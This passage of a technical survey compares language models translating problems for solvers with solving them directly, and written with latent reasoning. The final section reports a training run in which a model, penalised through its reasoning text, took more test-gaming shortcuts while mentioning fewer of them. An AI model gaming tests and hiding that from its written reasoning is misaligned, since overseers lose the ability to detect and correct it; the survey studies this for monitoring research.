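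Newer reasoning models are much better at planning directly than GPT-4 was, but they write out their reasoning at length before answering. Like the format tax, a comparison between them and models that translate problems for a solver therefore measures only the cost of requiring a stricter readable step.

Huang and Zhang (2024), in *On the Limit of Language Models as Planning Formalizers*, asked models to write both PDDL files from scratch. On 100 block problems, GPT-4o solved 60 by translating and 33 by planning directly. When nonsense words replaced the usual names, it solved 70 by translating and none by planning directly. But translating had no clear advantage for the reasoning model o3-mini, and on the more complex tasks DeepSeek-R1 did better when planning directly.

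*A Reality Check of Language Models as Formalizers on Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, 2025) found a clearer reversal in tests of four reasoning models on scheduling meetings, finding a free slot in several calendars, planning trips and solving logic grid puzzles. Translating the problems into code for a solver was less accurate than solving them directly in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and task, even though the models could revise their code up to five times.

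Revision removed most of the crashes and the cases where the solver found no answer, but not the wrong answers. In 80 translations examined by hand, most errors of meaning were wrongly stated constraints, such as using a start time as an end time. A solver can't catch these errors, because the incorrect schedule satisfies the constraints as stated.

Accuracy also depends on the model and the translation method. *PDDLCoder* (2026) reports that with DeepSeek V4 Flash, two direct planning methods beat every translation method tested except PDDLCoder itself, which lets the model use tools while it writes the PDDL. The ranking of the older methods varied by model.

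*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, 2025) removed translation errors from the comparison. On 360 new tasks based on a planning competition, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 directly, and the strongest classical planner solved 234. Planners need formal input, so a system that translated every task perfectly for this planner would still have solved no more than 234 under the same limits. Gemini did worse when the descriptions contained no meaningful names, but it remained competitive.

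### Problem size

Larger problems should favour translation, because the number of facts to write down grows much more slowly than the number of possible plans. *Language Models as Higher-Order Planning Formalizers* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 5 to 100 blocks. At 30 blocks, none of the three models solved more than 20% of problems by planning directly. When it translated instead, Gemini 3 Flash was right every time, even with 100 blocks. Qwen2.5-Coder, an older model that doesn't reason at length, stayed above 70% until 80 blocks but fell to 30% at 100. It reached 100% when it translated one sentence at a time.

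These figures overstate how often the full pipeline would produce a plan. The planner timed out on large problems, so Jiang and colleagues counted a translation as correct if it matched a reference file. The models also received the domain file, and the descriptions listed every starting fact in almost the same form as PDDL.

Translation can work less well as problems get larger. In the scheduling and puzzle experiments by Amonkar, Kayan and colleagues, accuracy on the fifth of problems with the most constraints was less than half that on the fifth with the fewest, in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Accumulating errors could explain part of this, as they did in the Sudoku task. *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?* (2025) also found that formal languages matched or beat plain text on simple tasks but did much worse than it on complex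 ones.

The sentence "There are 10,000 blocks, and all the even-numbered ones are in one stack" takes tens of thousands of lines to write in PDDL. On short descriptions of large problems like this one, even the best translators' accuracy sometimes fell by more than half as the problems grew. Jiang and colleagues had the models write a short Python program that generates the PDDL instead, and the strongest models then stayed accurate at every size in the main benchmark. A person would also find the short program much easier to check than the full PDDL file.

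### How formal the original text is

Huang and Zhang described the same block problems in three ways. The most formal version stated every precondition and effect almost word for word. The middle version used ordinary sentences but still explained terms such as "clear". The natural version left out whatever a person would take for granted. The table shows how many of 100 problems were solved by Gemma 2 27B, a mid-sized open model.

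| Wording | Planning directly | Translating to PDDL |
|---|---|---|
| Close to PDDL | 7 | 80 |
| Ordinary sentences, every rule stated | 3 | 10 |
| Natural | 11 | 0 |

Translating is ahead of planning directly by 73 problems when the wording is most formal, but behind by 11 when it is most natural. Stronger models also translated less accurately as the text became more natural, though GPT-4o still did better by translating than by planning directly. One reason is that a natural description may say only that a block is on top of a stack. A person infers that the block is clear, but models often leave that fact out of the file.

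Many benchmarks overstate translation accuracy because their text is already close to the formal language. A user who describes a problem informally should expect a larger loss of accuracy.

### Translators that solve the problem themselves

As with Program of Thoughts, the language model may work out the answer itself and write it into the program. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues examined 2,000 translations by three reasoning models and found that in 85% of the reasoning texts, the model did some of the solver's work, such as trying out meeting times. Most programs still searched for the answer from scratch, but 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran took at least part of their solution from the reasoning, and 47 of those just printed a finished answer.

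The solver's guarantee is lost when a program only prints an answer the model has already worked out. In 19 cases, a program printed a wrong answer from the model. When the model had reached a wrong answer but the program searched independently, the program was right 32% of the time. When the model's answer was correct, testing the output couldn't show whether the program had searched for the answer or only printed it.

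The researchers then replaced every name, time and place in two scheduling tasks with a placeholder, and gave the real values only to the finished program. The model could no longer work out the answer in advance, so the answer had to come from running the program. The model did 97% less solving in its reasoning. Accuracy rose by 2.6 points (95% confidence interval −0.5 to +5.9), so making the answer depend on the translation did not detectably reduce accuracy on these tasks. The method works only when a problem's values can be separated from its structure.

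### Reasoning shortcuts

Some systems learn their symbols from final answers alone. For example, a network reads two handwritten digits, a fixed rule adds them, and training checks only the sum. Even though the rule is correct, the network can misread both digits and still get the right sum, because different pairs of digits can add up to the same number.

Suppose the training set contains only 2s paired with 3s, labelled 5, and 2s paired with 4s, labelled 6. A network could learn to read every 2 as "3", every 3 as "2" and every 4 as "3". Its sums would be 3 + 2 = 5 and 3 + 3 = 6, so it would get every training example right while misreading every digit. Given a new pair, a 3 and a 4, it would answer 2 + 3 = 5 instead of 7.

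More generally, if the network reads 2s as some digit a, it must read 3s as 5 − a and 4s as 6 − a. This works for every a from 0 to 5, so six sets of meanings fit the training data perfectly, but only one is correct.

Marconato and colleagues studied this problem in 2023 under the name "reasoning shortcuts". *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2025) defines a shortcut as a case where a system predicts labels accurately and obeys its rules while giving its concepts the wrong meanings. In its example, a car must stop for a red light or a pedestrian, so the network can confuse the two and still stop correctly. Unlike leakage, a shortcut doesn't require extra information hidden in a score, so a symbol can have the wrong meaning even when it is just a digit or a yes or no.

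The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. In the digit example, labelling the images of 2s is enough, because the two sums then determine the other digits. Labelling takes time, and a task with many concepts may need labels for many of them.

Developers can also add training examples that rule out the wrong meanings. For example, a pair of 2s labelled 4 forces the network to read a 2 as "2", without any digit labels. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the constraints, where some symbols can be swapped without breaking a rule. A developer who found those symmetries would know which examples to add. *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) tests this approach on five versions of a digit task, with progressively more rules and label combinations.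 Digit accuracy is expected to improve as fewer wrong meanings remain possible.

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) proposes using prototypes, which are reference examples that the network compares with each new input. Other researchers train networks to express uncertainty about concepts whose meanings the data don't determine. This can warn a user about a shortcut, but someone still has to supply the information needed to determine the meaning.

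Removing a shortcut does not necessarily lower accuracy on the training task, because the correct meanings also produce the correct sums. It can raise accuracy on new combinations, such as the 3 and the 4.

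## Model comparisons: written reasoning against latent reasoning

Written reasoning gives a language model extra computation as well as text, so a latent-reasoning model is a fairer baseline for it than a model that answers immediately. A latent-reasoning model also computes in several steps before it answers, but it passes on the result of each step as a vector, a list of numbers with no agreed meaning. The accuracy lost by requiring written reasoning is then the latent model's accuracy minus the writing model's.

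### What a written step leaves out

For each token, a language model computes a hidden state, a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers that successive layers update. The final hidden state determines a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model picks one token, and only that token becomes the next input.

Chen, Leong and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Effective Supervision in Latent Chain-of-Thought*, compare the most information that each form of reasoning can carry, in bits:

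written reasoning: number of tokens × log₂(vocabulary size)

latent reasoning: number of vectors × numbers per vector × reliable bits per number

A token from a vocabulary of 128,000, like Llama 3's, carries at most 17 bits. A vector of 3,000 numbers could carry 3,000 bits even if each number had only one reliable bit. Both figures are upper limits. Real text carries less because grammar makes many tokens predictable, and Chen and colleagues warn that a vector may hold noise or accidental patterns instead of useful reasoning.

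Suppose a model assigns a 55% probability to starting with the ticket price and 45% to starting with the discount. When it writes one of them, the text doesn't show that the choice was close. A vector can represent both options, much as a decimal concept score can contain more information than a yes or no.

Even when a model reasons in text, some information about the problem can bypass the written words. Transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, store values that their layers computed for earlier tokens, and later steps can use them.

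### Why writing can still raise accuracy

A network has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many operations can build on one another in a single pass. It may run out of layers on a problem that needs a long chain of multiplications, each using the previous result. Writing a token starts another pass, so the model can continue from its last result. Latent reasoning has the same effect by feeding a vector back into the network, so written reasoning has this advantage only over answering without intermediate steps.

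Written reasoning carries intermediate results forward more exactly than latent reasoning. *Capabilities and Fundamental Limits of Latent Chain-of-Thought* (Zou, Xiong and Liu, 2026) describes writing as a way of discarding small errors. Suppose the running total is 56, and an error in the hidden state lowers the probability of "56" from 90% to 80%. A model that picks its most likely token still writes "56", and the next step starts from exactly that number. A latent model would pass the slightly wrong vector to the next step.

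In their analysis, each latent step adds a random error and multiplies the existing error by a factor L. After M steps, the expected squared error is the error from a single step times

(1 − L²ᴹ) ÷ (1 − L²)

The squared error after six steps is 18 times as large as after one step if L is 1.2, and 2.6 times as large if L is 0.8. The guarantee for text covers only errors too small to change the chosen token. A larger error can make the model write "65", and the text then preserves that wrong number exactly.

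### Coconut and looped transformers

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut. An ordinary language model converts its final hidden state into a token, then uses that token's vector as the next input. Coconut uses the hidden state itself instead. After a fixed number of these latent steps, the model switches back to text and writes its answer.

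The model learns this in stages, starting from written solutions.

1. It learns to write complete solutions.
2. The researchers replace the first written step with one or more latent steps, and the model learns to produce the remaining text and the answer.
3. They replace the second written step, then the third, until no written reasoning is left.

The training loss counts only the text that follows the latent steps. A latent step therefore doesn't have to reproduce the sentence it replaced, as long as it helps the model predict that text.

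The training stages seem to matter a great deal. When Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to reason latently using final answers alone, the model did no better than one with no reasoning steps. The training signal was concentrated on the first latent step and faded for later ones. Readable solutions can therefore help a model during training even if it never writes one afterwards.

A looped transformer does extra computation by running the same layers several times before it produces any output. Each loop updates the vectors at every position in the text, whereas Coconut adds one new vector at each step.

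### What each can compute

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (Xu and Sato, 2026) treats a problem as a set of operations, some of which need the results of others. The problem's size is the total number of operations, and its depth is the number of operations in the longest chain that must happen in order. For example, adding 64 numbers takes 63 additions, so the size is 63. The depth is 6, because 32 pairs can be added at once, then 16 pairs of the results, and so on, finishing in six rounds.

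They prove that written reasoning can solve such problems in a number of steps proportional to the size, and latent reasoning in a number proportional to the depth. The latent model needs more parameters, because it has to carry out many operations at once.

Another proof shows that written reasoning can't always match latent reasoning in the same number of steps. Suppose both kinds of model take about (log n)ᵏ steps on an input of length n, for some whole number k. With enough numerical precision, latent models can solve exactly the problems in the class TCᵏ, which are those that logic circuits can solve with a depth of about (log n)ᵏ and a number of gates that grows no faster than a power of n. Written reasoning can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹, which is a smaller class under a standard assumption in complexity theory. The proofs allow a different, larger model for each input length, so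 they establish what models could compute but not what training will produce.

Xu and Sato also trained looped and writing models on four tasks. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Task | 4 loops | 8 loops | 8 written steps | 64 written steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combining a sequence of 64 operations | 0.8 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 100.0 |
| Finding whether two points in a network connect | 95.8 | 99.0 | 81.0 | 100.0 |
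| Evaluating an arithmetic expression | 99.4 | 99.7 | 47.3 | 82.5 |
| Counting the edits between two strings | 72.9 | 90.7 | 76.5 | 94.8 |

With eight steps each, the looped models do better than written reasoning on every task. With 64 written steps, written reasoning matches or beats eight loops on every task except arithmetic expressions. On the first task, the looped model's accuracy rose from 0.8% with four loops to 100% with six, which fits the theory because combining 64 items in pairs takes six rounds.

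Written reasoning has the advantage when a problem calls for random sampling. For example, counting exactly how many ways a large map can be coloured so that no neighbouring countries match could take far too long, but for many such problems random samples give a good estimate. A model that reasons in writing can choose its tokens at random, so it can carry out the sampling in its text. The latent models in the analysis use no randomness until they write their output.

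Xu and Sato prove that writing models can approximate some counts and probabilities that these latent models can't, given a number of steps that grows no faster than a power of the input length. The proof assumes that randomness makes some counting problems easier. In an experiment on colourings, the looped model favoured a small subset of the valid ones, while the writing model came closer to choosing all of them equally often.

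This advantage comes from randomness and not from readability. A latent model that drew random numbers between its steps would fall outside the proof.

### Arithmetic and search in a small model

Zou and colleagues reprint results that Hao and colleagues obtained with GPT-2, an early language model with 124 million parameters. GSM8K is the set of grade-school word problems. In ProsQA, a search task, the model gets a list of facts such as "every zib is a wug", which form a branching network, and has to find the chain that leads to the right conclusion. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

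| Reasoning | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.5 | 76.7 |
| Written | 42.9 | 77.5 |
| Latent (Coconut) | 34.1 | 97.0 |

Compared with latent reasoning, written reasoning raised accuracy by 8.8 points on the word problems (GSM8K) and lowered it by 19.5 points on the search task (ProsQA). The latent model also used fewer tokens, about 8 instead of 25 on GSM8K and 14 instead of 49 on ProsQA.

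Hao and colleagues attribute the search result to the information a vector can hold. A model that writes out its reasoning has to commit to one branch at a time, and when it picked the wrong one, it often produced a link that wasn't in the facts. A latent step can represent several branches at once, so the model can drop the bad ones later. Zou and colleagues attribute the arithmetic result to the same property. A model that keeps several options open never commits to an exact number, so its errors build up.

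Later controls support this account for arithmetic but not for search. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues retrained Coconut on the small version of GPT-2 and removed its latent steps at test time (*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, 2026). Accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7% on GSM8K, so the model relied on those steps there, but only from 98.0% to 97.8% on ProsQA. A control model went through the same staged training with learned placeholder tokens instead of the hidden states that Coconut feeds back, and it scored 95.4% on ProsQA.

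The latent steps therefore can't explain most of the 19.5-point gap. The staged training seems to have taught GPT-2 to find the right conclusion with almost no intermediate steps. A model trained to write full chains did not learn this and scored only 79.0% in the same experiment. Requiring written steps was associated with lower accuracy on this task, but the more accurate method was closer to answering directly than to searching in hidden vectors.

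### Larger models

Early latent methods fell further behind written reasoning as models grew, but recent ones have closed most of the gap. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) present a method called LOTUS in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*. LOTUS places 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six blocks of 25, and loops the model over all of them six times. The model is trained to predict one token of a written solution at each position, so each block corresponds to one step of the solution, in order. When the model answers a question, it uses the vectors at these positions directly and never converts them to text.

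Ouali, Bulat and Tzimiropoulos (2026), in *What Matters for Latent Reasoning with Flow Matching*, use two networks in a method called FLaRe. The first learns to compress a written solution into eight vectors. The second learns to produce such vectors for a new question by refining random noise in steps, and then writes the answer.

The table gives accuracy on GSM8K in per cent. The two studies report different figures for written reasoning, so each latent score should be compared with the written score in the same row.

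| Model size (parameters) | Latent method | No reasoning | Latent | Written |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 124 million | LOTUS | 19.1 | 44.1 | 42.7 |
| 0.5 billion | FLaRe | 27.3 | 53.8 | 59.7 |
| 1 billion | LOTUS | 28.8 | 57.3 | 58.4 |
| 1 billion | FLaRe | 35.0 | 59.1 | 62.5 |
| 3 billion | LOTUS | 38.3 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| 3 billion | FLaRe | 39.2 | 65.2 | 72.4 |

Written reasoning is ahead in every row except the first. At 3 billion parameters, it leads LOTUS by 1.5 points and the best earlier method that Fan and colleagues tested at that size by 9.2 points. Coconut does much worse. Ouali and colleagues report 45.3% for it at 3 billion parameters, only 6 points above a model with no reasoning.

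LOTUS averaged 63.9% accuracy on three other sets of word problems, compared with 62.1% for written reasoning. Nearly all of the difference comes from one of the three sets.

The written solutions used in training account for part of LOTUS's accuracy. Without them, the 3-billion-parameter model scored 63.3% instead of 70.0%. That is still far above the score of the model with no reasoning, so training on answers alone can work, even though it failed with GPT-2.

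### Equal time and equal compute

These experiments compare reasoning time, and latent reasoning is faster, but none shows it outperforming written reasoning at equal compute. At 3 billion parameters, with solutions written as compact formulas, LOTUS took 133 milliseconds to reason, compared with 339 for written reasoning. With solutions in full sentences, LOTUS took 141 milliseconds and written reasoning took 964, with almost the same accuracy (68.1% and 68.4%). FLaRe reached 97% of the accuracy of written reasoning in about a quarter of the time.

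Speed is a poor guide to the amount of computation, because a graphics processor can work on many positions at once. LOTUS runs six loops over 150 positions, which makes 900 position updates. A compact written solution needs about 25 updates, one per token, by the count for GPT-2. LOTUS therefore probably does many times more arithmetic than the model that writes formulas. These tests ran one question at a time, which leaves the processor with spare capacity. On a server that handles many questions together, LOTUS might lose some of its speed advantage.

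Xu and Sato also count steps rather than arithmetic operations. They acknowledge that this may look unfair because each loop recomputes the whole sequence, but they argue that the two methods take similar time per step.

If the limit is time, latent reasoning is probably more accurate on these problems, because a model that writes out its reasoning would seldom finish a solution in 133 milliseconds. But nearly all GSM8K solutions have six steps or fewer, and LOTUS has a fixed number of blocks, so these results are weak evidence about problems on which a model writes thousands of tokens.

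A model can also combine written and latent reasoning. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) describes a programming model that runs its layers twice for each token and can write out its reasoning. On reasoning-heavy benchmarks, using both raised accuracy by more than the sum of the gains from each alone. The paper suggests that the written reasoning splits a problem into steps, while the second pass improves the computation within each step.

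### Whether the answer follows the reasoning

Ouali and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on its reasoning, using pairs of questions that differ in one number, such as 12 tickets or 15. They inserted the model's reasoning for the second question into the first and checked whether the model then gave the second question's answer.

It did so in 97% of pairs with written reasoning, 37% to 40% with FLaRe, depending on the training stage, and 7% to 32% with three earlier latent methods. Some of the failures occurred because the latent reasoning was already wrong. Among pairs where FLaRe had answered both questions correctly, the figures rose to 76% and 91%. So in these small models, the written reasoning determined the answer, while latent models often answered partly from the question itself.

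Researchers can also try to convert latent steps back into text. For LOTUS, the most likely token at each position matched the written solution 71% of the time. On about half of the questions, FLaRe's vectors decoded into a solution with every intermediate result in the right order. At 1 billion parameters, answers taken from the decoded text were correct 62.6% of the time, compared with 59.1% when the model answered directly from the vectors. The decoder is larger, at 3 billion parameters, which may account for some of the gain.

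Text decoded from latent reasoning can't replace written reasoning as a check, because it may contain steps the model didn't use. Earlier researchers had credited CODI, a latent method, with working out intermediate results step by step. Aswal and colleagues found that these results appeared at least as often in their placeholder control as in CODI.

Latent steps also seem to affect each other differently from written ones. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, disabled one step at a time in models of up to 4 billion parameters. Each written step mainly affected the next one, while the effect of a latent step often skipped to a much later one. A person who read the decoded latent steps in order could therefore miss how the model reached its answer.

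### The cost of keeping written reasoning readable

Developers who choose written reasoning still have to keep it useful to readers. They can train a model for this directly, but Kirchner and Chen's early attempt in 2024 led to the legibility tax of about 20 points. Kim and Lee later avoided nearly all of a similar loss by splitting the work between two models, which suggests that much of the loss came from asking one model to both solve the problem and present the solution clearly.

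Training can also make reasoning less informative without making it harder to read. Google found an example while preparing its Gemini 4 Argon model, which Dragan and Popa (2026) introduce in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. In one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts had accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. A model takes a shortcut when it earns a high score without doing the task properly, for example by making a program print exactly what the tests expect instead of fixing it.

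Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), states that words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

The 61% figure is based on word counts, so it overstates how many shortcuts the model left unmentioned. The share it mentioned fell from 88.8% to 63.6%. A person reading the reasoning would still have found most of the shortcuts, but would have missed more than a third instead of about a ninth.

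The result comes from one small run that was not part of any released model. In a comparable run without the accidental access to the reasoning, Google found that the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, so the penalty is the likely cause. A model can avoid such a penalty by giving up the shortcut or by no longer writing about it, and the second option lets it keep the high score.

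These figures show that a developer can't judge a readable step by how it reads, but they don't measure any loss of accuracy because none of them compares how well the models did the task. The text may remain fluent while the model uses its hidden states, to which the penalty doesn't apply, to decide to take a shortcut. Some models also have considerable control over what they write. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher on a benchmark of this ability than any current model.

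How much computation can move out of the text depends on the task. If a model can solve a problem in one pass, it doesn't need the written steps, and training can change them without changing the answer. On ProsQA, for example, GPT-2 was almost as accurate without intermediate steps as with them. If the problem needs more operations in sequence than the network has layers, the model has to write down some intermediate results unless it has another way to store them and continue computing. Looped transformers provide one, so each extra loop reduces how much a model has to write down.
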